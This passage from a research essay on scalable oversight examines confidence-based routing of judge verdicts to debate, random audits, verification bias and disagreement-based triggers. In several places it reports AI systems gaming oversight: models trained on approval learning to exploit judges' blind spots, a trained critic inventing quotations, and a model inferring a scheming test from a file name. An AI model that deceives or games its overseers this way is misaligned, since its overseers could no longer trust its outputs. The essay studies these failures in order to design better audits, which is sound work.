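- with debate on everything, 0.49 × 0.667 + 0.21 × 0.500 + 0.21 × 0.202 + 0.09 × 0.131 = 49%

"Canberra" earns the reward in the remaining 36% of cases under routing and 51% if everything is debated. Debating everything would therefore barely teach the model the right answer, but it would remove most of the incentive to give the wrong one, which routing would leave strong. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has asked whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to confident ratings. That might help on most questions, but here it would favour the wrong answer, because the confident judges prefer "Sydney" by 49 to 9.

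A judge's low overall error rate gives limited protection, because training a model changes which claims the judge sees. A judge who is wrong about 1% of ordinary claims can be wrong about most of a model's claims if the model has learned to draw them from that 1%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training AI systems for human approval will leave their safety research with the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

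All of this depends on someone training the model on the routed verdicts. If a company uses a router only to check a finished model's answers, the model gets no reward for fooling the judge, and the errors don't become more common. Developers may still choose between versions of a model by how often judges approve their answers, which favours the more persuasive version. But choosing among a few versions exerts much less pressure than rewarding thousands of answers, so this premise mostly fails for a router used only in evaluation.

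The model must also be able to find the judge's weaknesses. This seems to be easy, at least in school mathematics. Wang measured how many training steps it took for a judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions to rise 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. The average was between 13 and 49 steps, depending on the pairing of model and judge, even though most of the judges were larger than the models they judged.

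### How escaped errors come to light

If a question isn't debated, the only record is the judge's verdict and confidence level. Nobody has argued the other side, and results from debated questions are a poor guide to the rest, because the judge was unsure about the debated ones.

The figures an operator watches may even improve as the problem grows. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, reward rose while accuracy fell, and the researchers could detect the drop only because the mathematics problems had known answers. If training made judges confident in more wrong answers, a router would send fewer questions to debate, and the operator would also see costs fall.

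Evidence of an error can also come from outside the workflow, such as when a program crashes, a customer complains, or another judge disagrees. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields later work corrects errors that reviewers missed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields such as psychology. Bowkis and colleagues think it would come too late for a mistaken verdict that an advanced AI system is safe to release, because the system could do catastrophic harm before anyone found the mistake.

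Users who share the judge's misconception will accept "Sydney" and may complain about "Canberra", so an operator who relied on complaints could end up penalising right answers. Spot checks by the developers have the same problem. Wen and colleagues warn that developers can fall for the same errors as everyone else. Their programming reviewers made more mistakes after training, even though they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds compared with 540).

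An automated detector did no better, performing little above chance on Wen and colleagues' models. It was similar to a method from earlier research that reads a model's internal activity. That method had almost perfectly identified the bad outputs of a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its instructions.

Outside evidence weakens the premise that oversight most needs to catch these errors, to the extent that the evidence arrives before the harm and comes from people or tests that do not depend on the judge's belief. It often meets both conditions, as when people notice a wrong delivery date within the week.

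### Whether each error does more damage

The best reason to doubt that confident errors should come first is that the errors oversight research was meant to catch may mostly be made by unsure judges. AISI describes scalable oversight as a way to handle behaviour that humans can't judge efficiently, and a sensible judge will often be unsure about such questions. For example, someone with no training in mathematics who has to assess a proof will probably report low confidence, and routing will send the proof to debate. Errors made by unsure judges may also be more common than confident ones. In the workload, 147 of the judge's 250 initial errors were on questions that went to debate (derived). In the COVID-19 experiment, debate corrected unsure judges more often than sure ones.

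*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement and, separately, verification limited by the judge's expertise. Confidence-based routing mainly addresses limited expertise, in cases where judges recognise that limit. It does little about bias, but that does not show that bias causes more harm than limited expertise does.

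Misconceptions may also be easy to fix. An operator who knows that judges confuse Sydney with Canberra can correct them in one sentence, and the research on hypercorrection suggests that people remember corrections to their confident mistakes well. But this works only for misconceptions that are already known. If developers keep training a model on the judges' verdicts, it may start making mistakes that the instructions do not cover.

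There are reasons to expect a confident error to do more harm than other errors. People may act on a sure verdict without checking it, and if judges share the error, it will recur each time the question comes up. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. The 229 COVID-19 debates in the top confidence band corrected 23 wrong verdicts and overturned 21 right ones, a net gain of two right verdicts. The other 219 debates had a net gain of 29. For a debate to do as much good on average in the top band as elsewhere, an error there would have to do about 15 times as much harm (derived: (29 / 219) / (2 / 229)).

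The factor is so large because high stakes increase both the harm from the errors that debate introduces and the benefit from the errors it corrects. If debate corrected no more errors than it introduced in the top band, which is also consistent with the data, no factor would be large enough.

The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful, however. Suppose the corrected errors are the more harmful kind, because judges share them and training spreads them, while the new errors are scattered and do no more harm than an unsure judge's. The factor then falls to (29 × 229 / 219 + 21) / 23, or about 2.2 (derived). This lower factor is more plausible, but it assumes that nobody trains the debaters to talk judges out of right answers. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further, the trained critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and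 the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more accurate.

Debate also has to change the judge's mind for the right reason. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Kenton and colleagues tested this by rewarding a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately when trained to do that directly, but it improved only slowly at persuading the judge of the correct verdict.

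### When the argument holds

Confident errors deserve priority when the available judges tend to make the same mistake, when developers train a model on the verdicts or repeatedly select for approval, and when the mistake does serious harm before outside evidence exposes it. Debate is the right response only if it corrects enough of these errors without overturning too many correct verdicts. If it can't, the errors may still be the most harmful ones, but the operator needs another way to catch them.

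Some of these conditions can make up for the absence of others. A very harmful shared error can deserve attention even if nobody trains on the verdicts, and strong training pressure can make a rare error common. But the error must be correctable however high the stakes, because a check that introduces as much harm as it removes is not worthwhile.

### A trivia misconception

The Sydney error is shared almost by definition, and the calculation above shows how training could spread it. But that is little reason to debate every such question. A wrong capital rarely does much harm, anyone can check it in a reference work, and the operator can warn every judge at once. The sensible response is to look up factual claims automatically, whatever the judge's confidence, and save debate for claims that a search can't settle. If thousands of small factual errors entered a model's training, the total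 harm could be larger, but correcting them by search would still take less effort than debating them.

### Code that looks safe

A reviewer might approve a piece of code with 95% confidence because it resembles code that has worked before. The reviewers in the study by Wen and colleagues often looked first for familiar mistakes, such as a line that reads past the end of a list, and wrote a few simple tests. After training, the model made fewer of these mistakes. Some of its wrong programs passed all of a reviewer's three to five tests, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. This happened even where the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%.

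Those programs show that a model can learn to satisfy the checks a reviewer habitually makes. They were harder to read than the earlier ones, so they don't show that familiar-looking code is more dangerous. Reviewers may miss other mistakes because a human programmer would rarely make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could infer the test's purpose from that name.

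Faults differ in how much harm they do and how soon people notice them. A crash in the first hour reveals the reviewer's mistake and does little harm, whereas a security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. If developers also reward the model for code that reviewers approve, such errors meet all the conditions for priority except perhaps correctability.

Criticism of code is often easy to check, because the critic can supply an input that makes the program fail and the reviewer can run it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports experiments on code and logic, found that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. One critical message on each confident approval might therefore achieve most of what a full debate would. The same post advises checking beforehand that the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and that the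 judge verifies criticisms instead of taking them on trust. A reviewer who believed every criticism would reject good code.

Of the three cases, this one supports the argument best, provided that the model is trained on reviewers' approval. If developers instead reward code that passes thorough hidden tests, a reviewer's false certainty has much less influence on what the model learns.

### A contested medical claim

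Suppose a judge is sure that a vaccine does not prevent severe illness, when the best evidence shows that it does. The stakes are higher than in either of the other cases, because people who act on the verdict could die. But many other people are just as sure of the opposite. Because the error is common in one group of judges and rare in another, a panel drawn from both would reveal the disagreement at once, even if every member was confident. The panel would still miss mistakes that both groups make. Mainstream judges were hardly more accurate than sceptics in the COVID-19 experiment, so an operator should not assume that only sceptics make confident errors.

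Training could make this worse without any single judge noticing. A model rewarded for each user's approval might learn to tell believers and sceptics different things. Both groups would report high confidence, so their verdicts would skip debate. Medical outcomes would be slow to expose the problem, because one patient's recovery or death seldom shows whether a general claim is true.

Whether debate is the right remedy is less clear. In the COVID-19 experiment, it barely helped the most confident judges. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their results come from mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when answers can't be checked that way. Deciding what counts as an error on a contested claim also requires evidence that doesn't come from the judges. On such questions, an operator has good reason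 not to accept one judge's confident verdict, but asking a second judge with different beliefs may be a better first step than holding a debate.

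## Random audits of the questions that skipped assistance

An operator who debates only the unsure verdicts learns how often those are wrong, but not how often the rest are. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong on about 40% of the 280 sentences that went to people. If the correct verdicts on the other 1,638 had been unknown, the AI's overall accuracy could have been anywhere from 9%, with every unchecked verdict wrong, to 94%, with every one right (derived from 169 / 1,918 and 1,807 / 1,918). Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) give a general formula for such bounds in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* and warn that concentrating checks on low-confidence outputs can hide errors among the confident ones.

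A random audit replaces that range with an estimate. Someone checks a randomly chosen sample of the skipped questions, whatever the judge's confidence.

### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers know this problem as verification bias, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed in 1983. It arises when the result of an initial test influences who gets the definitive one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most of those with abnormal scans then have a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with normal scans do.

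| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan | Share of cancers with an abnormal scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 100 | 400 | |
| Cancers among those biopsied | 50 of 75 | 5 of 40 | 50 / 55 = 91% |
| Estimated cancers among all | 67 | 50 | 67 / 117 = 57% |

The last row uses Begg and Greenes's correction. It assumes that people with the same scan result are equally likely to have cancer whether or not they had a biopsy, so 5 cancers in 40 biopsies gives an estimate of 50 in 400 people.

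In routing, low confidence corresponds to an abnormal scan, and a wrong verdict corresponds to a cancer. The escape share is then the share of cancers with a normal scan, which is 9% in the raw figures and 43% after correction for verification bias (derived). *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980.

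Computer scientists call a related difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail as its example. Researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released them, so the judge's decisions determine which outcomes are available for testing an algorithm. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in current AI evaluation, where the data often come from the decision system that researchers hope to improve.

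Common corrections for selective labels require every case to have some chance of being labeled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely realistic, because cases people find very easy may never be labeled. Confidence-based routing creates the same problem by design, and reweighting the debated questions cannot fix it. A random audit solves it by giving every skipped question a known chance of being checked.

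### How to run an audit

1. After the judge has recorded a batch of verdicts, the operator lists the skipped questions and draws a sample with a random number generator. Drawing afterwards prevents the judge from taking special care over the audited questions.
2. The operator records each question's chance of selection.
3. An auditor establishes the right answer without seeing the judge's verdict or confidence.
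4. The operator weights each error by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a question had a 5% chance, an error on it counts as 20.
5. The operator reports the estimate with an interval.

If *N* questions skipped the debate and question *i* had chance *p*ᵢ of selection, the estimated residual error rate is

(1 / *N*) × the sum of 1 / *p*ᵢ over the audited questions with wrong verdicts.

Statisticians call this a Horvitz–Thompson estimate. It is right on average however inaccurate the judge's confidence is, provided that the auditor is right.

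The third step is the hardest to do well. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a careful version, in which three reviewers examined 400 pairs of cases drawn at random from the 6,913 pairs that researchers had accepted into a dataset. The reviewers answered without seeing the models' judgments or each other's answers, then discussed their disagreements. But they took the original labels as correct, so the audit could not reveal mistakes in those labels.

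An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* clean checks is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3 / *n*. This gives the rule of three: after *n* checks without an error, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3 / *n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples of more than 30, so that surgeons would not mistake a run of operations without complications for proof of safety. An operator needs about 300 clean checks to put the limit at 1%.

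### What 82 checks can show

The AI's verdicts were wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that skipped human rating, a residual error rate of 7.6%. An operator who did not know this could audit a random 5% of them. Those 82 sentences would include about six errors on average.

If the auditor finds exactly six, the estimate is 7.3%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 15%, or about 50 to 250 escaped errors. Another random draw of 82 could easily contain two errors or eleven. The next table shows what larger audits would achieve, and all its figures are derived. The last column covers a misconception that affects 1% of the sentences, or 16.

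| Sentences checked | Average errors found | Margin of error | Chance that none of the 16 is in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (5%) | 6 | ±5.6 points | 44% |
| 164 (10%) | 13 | ±3.9 points | 18% |
| 328 (20%) | 25 | ±2.6 points | 3% |

Even when the misconception appears in the sample, it may look like an isolated mistake, because a 5% audit has only about a 19% chance of including two or more of the 16 sentences (derived).

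Small audits also often miss changes in the error rate. If training doubled the residual error rate from 7.6% to 15.3% between two 5% audits, the difference would be statistically significant only about 35% of the time (derived). An operator can pool several audits for a more precise estimate, but this assumes that the error rate stayed the same between them.

The escape share is just as uncertain. The AI made about 111 errors on the 280 low-confidence sentences, so six errors in the audit imply an escape share of 52%. Three would imply 35%, and ten would imply 64% (all derived). No errors would give an estimate of 0%, but by the rule of three there could still be up to about 60 escaped errors, for an escape share of 35% (derived).

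Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical screening. In their example, the estimated share of cancers with an abnormal scan rises from 77% to 87% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans reveal one cancer instead of two. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when checks find very few missed cases.

### When to sample some questions more heavily

An operator can divide the skipped questions into groups, for example by topic or confidence, and randomly audit some groups at a higher rate than others.

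Suppose 138 of the 1,638 sentences are about health, and the operator suspects a misconception there. The auditor checks 41 health sentences and finds 12 errors, then checks 41 of the other 1,500 sentences and finds 2. Without weighting, the error rate would appear to be 14 / 82 = 17%. Weighting each sample by the size of its group gives an estimated 12 × 138 / 41 = 40 errors among the health sentences and 2 × 1,500 / 41 = 73 among the rest, for a total of 113 in 1,638, or 6.9% (all derived).

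The operator now knows much more about the health sentences and less about the others. Finding one more error in the small sample of the other 1,500 would add 37 errors to the estimated total and raise the overall rate to 9.2% (derived).

For the most precise overall estimate, the number of checks in a stratum should be proportional to

*N*ₛ × √(*e*ₛ(1 − *e*ₛ)),

where *N*ₛ is the size of the stratum and *e*ₛ its error rate. This rule, called Neyman allocation, favours large strata and those with error rates near 50%, where each check is hardest to predict. The operator doesn't know the error rates in advance, so Choi and colleagues describe a pilot of ten checks per stratum to estimate them.

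In their simulations, this refinement hardly mattered. They divided GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, into strata by confidence and repeatedly drew samples of 200. Checking the same number of answers in each stratum gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in estimated accuracy, because most answers were in a few large strata that got too few checks. Checking in proportion to stratum size reduced the error to 2.46 points, and Neyman allocation based on the true error rates reduced it only slightly further, to 2.41.

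Sampling a stratum more heavily is therefore mainly useful when the operator wants to learn about that stratum, or when errors there would do more harm. The other strata still need some checks, because any of them could contain an unsuspected misconception.

### Measuring errors and catching them

A 5% audit finds only about 5% of the escaped errors, or six on average. Correcting those six would raise the fact-checking system's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Finding each error takes about 13 random checks, compared with 2.5 among the low-confidence sentences (all derived). An operator who wants to remove errors directly will do better by checking questions that are likely to be wrong.

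An audited error can help the operator find others, though. If one of the six comes from the misconception about 16 sentences and the auditor recognises it, the operator can search for the other 15.

Pathologists diagnose disease from tissue samples, and some institutions have a second pathologist re-examine part of the work. *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a 2008 study by Stephen Raab and colleagues that compared the two kinds of review at one institution. Over five years, pathologists there reviewed nearly 7,500 randomly selected cases and found errors in 2.6%, including major errors in 0.4%. They then reviewed 380 cases in five subspecialties known for difficult diagnoses and found errors in 13.2%, including major errors in 3.2%.

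Random review found about one major error in every 280 cases, and focused review found about one in every 32 (derived). But focused review gives little information about the cases it didn't cover. The random review covered 3.5% of all the institution's cases and found 27 major errors, which implies about 770 in total (derived). An administrator would need that total to decide how much review the laboratory should do.

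These counts depend on one pathologist disagreeing with another. The College of American Pathologists cautions that not all disagreements are mistakes. If both pathologists learned to misread the same pattern, neither kind of review would record an error.

Tax authorities face the same choice on a larger scale. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 returns a year at random to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. It also audits returns that a statistical model, trained on the random audits, predicts are wrong. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They used the recorded results of random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate several methods of selecting 600 returns a year.

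| Selection method | Unpaid tax found | Average bias in estimated underpayment | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Adaptive | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |

Auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found the most money, but the model's estimates for the whole population were badly biased. The adaptive method groups returns by predicted underpayment and samples the riskier groups more often. Each return keeps a known chance of selection, so weighting audited returns by the inverse of that chance removes the bias. But the resulting estimate varies about 1.7 times as much as one from a purely random sample of the same size.

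A router's operator could likewise give suspicious verdicts a higher chance of an audit. But the IRS model had 500 pieces of information about each return, while a router predicts error mainly from confidence, which is high on every skipped question. The operator would need other signals to tell which of those verdicts are suspicious. Until reliable signals are available, a plain random sample is a sensible start, and its results can later help train a better predictor.

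### When the auditor shares the misconception

These calculations assume that the auditor knows the correct answers. An auditor who also believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will mark the judge's answer as correct. Having the same auditor check more questions would make the operator more confident in the estimate without correcting this error.

Ordinary mistakes by auditors are easier to handle. Suppose an auditor catches a fraction *d* of wrong verdicts and wrongly disputes a fraction *f* of right ones. The measured error rate is then

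*m* = *de* + *f*(1 − *e*),

which the operator can solve for the true rate, *e* = (*m* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). Choi and colleagues derive an equivalent correction for accuracy.

The correction can be large. Individual raters in the study by Jain and colleagues were right 75.1% of the time. If one of them audited the 1,638 sentences with that accuracy on both right and wrong verdicts, the measured error rate would be about 29% instead of 7.6%, mostly because the rater would dispute some right verdicts. Correcting for the rater's mistakes would remove this bias, but with 82 checks the margin of error would be about ±20 percentage points, too wide to be useful (all derived).

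To apply the correction, the operator must know *d* and *f*, and both must be the same for every kind of question. A shared misconception violates both conditions. The auditor may catch most ordinary slips but almost no errors that come from the misconception, so a value of *d* measured on slips will be much too high. The operator could measure *d* separately on misconception questions, but would need a list of those questions and an answer key written by someone who does not share the misconception.

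In the hypothetical workload, 616 questions skipped the debate. The judge was wrong on 54 of the 558 ordinary questions and 49 of the 58 misconception questions. Suppose a second judge from the same population audits all 616, is right on 80% of the ordinary questions and 30% of the misconception questions, and makes mistakes independently of the first. The measured error rate would be 26% on the ordinary questions, against a true rate of 10%, and 36% on the misconception questions, against a true rate of 84% (all derived). The operator would greatly underestimate the difference between the two kinds of question.

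### Choosing an auditor

The next table compares five possible auditors on those 616 questions, where the true residual error rate is 17%. We assume that the auditor with different beliefs is right on 80% of both kinds of question, that the expert is right on 95%, and that documents settle 90% of questions, always correctly. The debate changes the original judge's verdicts at the rates Rahman and colleagues found in their top confidence band. All the counts are derived.

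| Auditor | Ordinary errors caught (of 54) | Misconception errors caught (of 49) | Right verdicts disputed (of 513) | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar judge | 43 | 15 | 107 | 27% |
| Judge with different beliefs | 43 | 39 | 103 | 30% |
| Original judge after a debate | 18 | 16 | 67 | 16% |
| Expert | 51 | 47 | 26 | 20% |
| Documents | 49 | 44 | 0 | 15% |

The debate gives almost exactly the right error rate by coincidence, because the 67 right verdicts it overturns nearly cancel out the 69 errors it misses (derived). A plausible error rate is therefore not enough to judge an auditor by. Someone also has to examine a sample of its decisions, including the verdicts it confirmed.

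**A similar judge** is the cheapest choice, especially if both are AI models, but the evidence on AI auditors is discouraging. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that score text against a rubric and report a confidence. It compared each classifier's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded items, such as essays and dialogues, with the verdicts of language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time and as the Decider 86.5% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been about 50% and 48%.

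More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors. But on the sets with several human raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed with each other, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous items.

If an AI auditor repeated 96% of a judge's errors, it would miss all six errors in the 82-item audit about 78% of the time (0.96⁶, derived). In those cases, if it also disputed no correct verdicts, the operator would find no errors and use the rule of three to put the error rate below 3.7%, half its true value.

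An AI auditor can have high overall accuracy despite this weakness. An auditor that approved every verdict on the 1,638 sentences would be 92.4% accurate and find no errors (derived). In Choi and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate at checking GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro. Yet even under favourable assumptions, calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as having people audit the answers directly. Only 6 of 56 pairings of model and AI auditor reduced the number of human labels needed on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. GPT-5.5 accepted 40.2% of the wrong answers it checked on MMMU-Pro.

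**A judge with different beliefs** is more likely to expose a misconception. In the table, changing the auditor raises the number of misconception errors caught from 15 to 39. But a disagreement shows only that one of the two judges is wrong, so the operator still has to settle the 103 correct verdicts that the auditor disputes. This auditor is most useful for finding questions that need an expert or a document.

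An expert makes fewer mistakes but costs more, so experts are easier to afford for an audit than for every question. Experts in one field can still share that field's mistakes. They also make slips, which matter a great deal when most verdicts are right. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* simulated reviews of 100 radiologists with an overall error rate of 17%. In one version, the reviewers erred on 13% of cases. If each case had two possible readings and the errors were independent, these reviewers would disagree with the original reading 26% of the time (derived), well above the true error rate. A panel of experts who work separately and then resolve their disagreements would remove many slips, but not the mistakes they all share.

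**The assisted protocol** can also serve as an audit if the operator runs a debate on a random sample of skipped questions. A debate assigns someone to argue against the confident verdict, which no other auditor in the table does. The operator should still not treat the judge's new verdict as the truth, because debate can harm right verdicts, as the table shows, and its effect varies between judges. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068).

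A debate might work better as a source of evidence for an expert, who would check the debaters' claims and decide. Consultancy is a poorer choice because it can make a wrong judge more confident. Rahman and colleagues found that among mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment who were wrong both before and after assistance, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and by 9.9% after debate.

**Documentary evidence** depends least on what the auditor believes. The auditor can answer the Sydney question with an atlas and confirm a bug by running the program on an input that makes it fail. The auditor has to check the evidence for every sampled question, because someone who checks only when in doubt will skip the questions they are confidently wrong about. If the auditor starts from the sources the judge relied on, both may make the same mistake.

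People can still misread the evidence they find. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters search results and quotations while hiding the AI's verdict helped them when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. The benefit disappeared as the raters improved with practice, so an operator can't assume that a type of evidence that helps auditors at first will keep helping them.

Auditors cannot look up the right answer to some questions, such as whether a new mathematical argument is sound or whether an AI system is safe to release. For these questions, an audit can measure only how often a careful second opinion differs from the first, and the operator should report the result as a disagreement rate. The IRS has a similar problem with misreporting that its auditors find hard to detect, and it adjusts its estimates statistically to account for what they miss. To make such an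 adjustment for an AI judge, an operator would need an independent estimate of the errors that its auditors miss.

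## Mandatory inspection and signals other than confidence

A random audit estimates how many errors escape, but it corrects only those in the sample. To catch more, an operator has to change which questions get help, either by requiring help on some questions regardless of the judge's confidence or by selecting questions using a different signal.

In the hypothetical workload of 1,000 questions, the judge decided 616 without a debate and got 103 of them wrong, including 49 of the 58 misconception questions.

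### A minimum chance of inspection

The simplest rule gives every question at least a fixed chance of a debate. Questions the judge is unsure about always go to debate, and so does a random share of the rest. The judge sees the debate and decides again, so nobody has to establish the right answer, as they would in an audit.

A 5% minimum would send about 31 of the 616 questions to debate, and the judge would be wrong on about 5 of them. A 20% minimum would send 123, including 21 errors (derived). This is inefficient, but any kind of error that recurs would soon be sent to debate. With a 5% minimum, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the first 59 questions affected by a mistaken belief goes to debate. With a 20% minimum, the same chance is reached within 14 (derived).

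The rule helps less with training. In the earlier calculation, judges rewarded the answer "Sydney" 64% of the time under routing and 49% of the time if they saw a debate on everything. A 20% minimum lowers the 64% only to 61%, so a model would still learn the wrong answer. The operator can lower it further without more debates. If a debate changes a sure judge's verdict, the operator counts that change five times, because only one in five such verdicts gets a debate. "Sydney" then earns an average reward of 49%, the same as with a debate on everything (all derived). However, rewards become noisier, since a few debated verdicts have a large effect.

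### Classes that always get help

An operator can also specify types of questions that always go to debate, because mistakes on them would be serious or because judges are known to have misconceptions about them.

A class of questions is most useful when the operator knows where judges go wrong but doesn't know the answer to each question. For example, many capitals are not the largest city in their country or state, and anyone can recognise a question about a capital without knowing the answer.

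A broad class is a problem because it includes many questions that judges get right. At the rates measured for the most confident COVID-19 judges, debate breaks even when 28% of verdicts are wrong. In the workload, a class would reach that level if about a quarter of its skipped questions were misconception questions (derived).

An operator who recognised every misconception question would debate exactly those 58 and reach all 49 errors. If the operator recognised only half of them and included 5% of the ordinary questions by mistake, there would be almost as many debates, 57, but they would reach only 27 errors (derived). The operator would still miss misconceptions that nobody has thought of.

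Choosing classes by their stakes has another problem, because judges may be no more likely to err on high-stakes questions than on others. If 17% of the skipped verdicts in such a class were wrong, as in the workload overall, debate would overturn more right verdicts than wrong ones, and the new errors would also be on high-stakes questions. High stakes are therefore a better reason to bring in an expert or run a test than to hold the same debate more often.

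### Disagreement as the trigger

Another option is to have a second judge answer independently and hold a debate whenever the two verdicts differ. This works no matter how confident the first judge is, as long as the second judge doesn't make the same mistake.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much a second judge can expose. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates at which two judges accept false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Both judges accept a false claim at the rate

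*FA* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

and the share of the more accurate judge's errors that disagreement exposes is

*C* = 1 − *FA* / min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

If one judge accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, disagreement between them exposes 90% of the second judge's errors. That share falls to 53% if their errors have a correlation of 0.28, and to zero if the first judge shares all of the second judge's errors (derived).

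Gorbett and colleagues measured this for 15 language models by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read from each model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. On average, a second model exposed 39% or 43% of the better model's errors, depending on the type of probe. Pairing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, shared errors were slightly more common across families. This is because the rate in the formula also depends on how often each judge is wrong, so an unrelated but less accurate second judge may be no improvement.

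Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

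However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If a single dissenting model could trigger a debate even when outvoted, at least about 90% of the majority's errors would go to debate (1 − 1.6 / 15.7). Many right verdicts would go too, because one mistake by the weakest model would trigger a debate. Errors on which every model agrees would still go undebated, and no measure of agreement can detect them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the rate of such errors the "shared-error floor".

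A signal that takes less work to obtain is how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that confidently but wrongly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. A second model assigned that year a low probability. On MMLU exam questions, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. But for one pair of about equally accurate models answering trivia questions, it scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

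Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But this test misses consistent misconceptions, such as when a judge accepts that Sydney is Australia's capital and denies that Canberra is.

Disagreement between the judge and the AI under review is a poor trigger for debate if the judge's task is to approve or reject the AI's answer. Every wrong approval is an agreement, so none would go to debate. The judge could answer the question before seeing the AI's answer, but an AI trained for approval may learn to give the answer the judge already believes.

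### Asking what others will answer

People who know better than the majority often know that they are in the minority. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses this in a method called "surprisingly popular". Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

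One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say "yes" and expect almost everyone to agree. Those who say "no" probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect others to get it wrong. Fewer people say "yes" than the group predicted, so the method picks "no". When asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, most people rightly say "yes", and more than the group predicted, so the method picks "yes".

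Prelec and colleagues use a model of perfectly rational respondents to prove that votes and confidence alone cannot always identify the right answer. The respondents don't know whether the city is the capital, but they know what share of people would say yes in either case. For Philadelphia, 95% would say yes if it were the capital and 67% if it were not. For Columbia, the shares are 67% and 17%. The average predictions in the table come from this model.

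| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (right) | Yes (right) |

The two questions have opposite correct answers but identical votes and confidence, so only the predictions distinguish them. A confidence-based router would treat both the same at any threshold.

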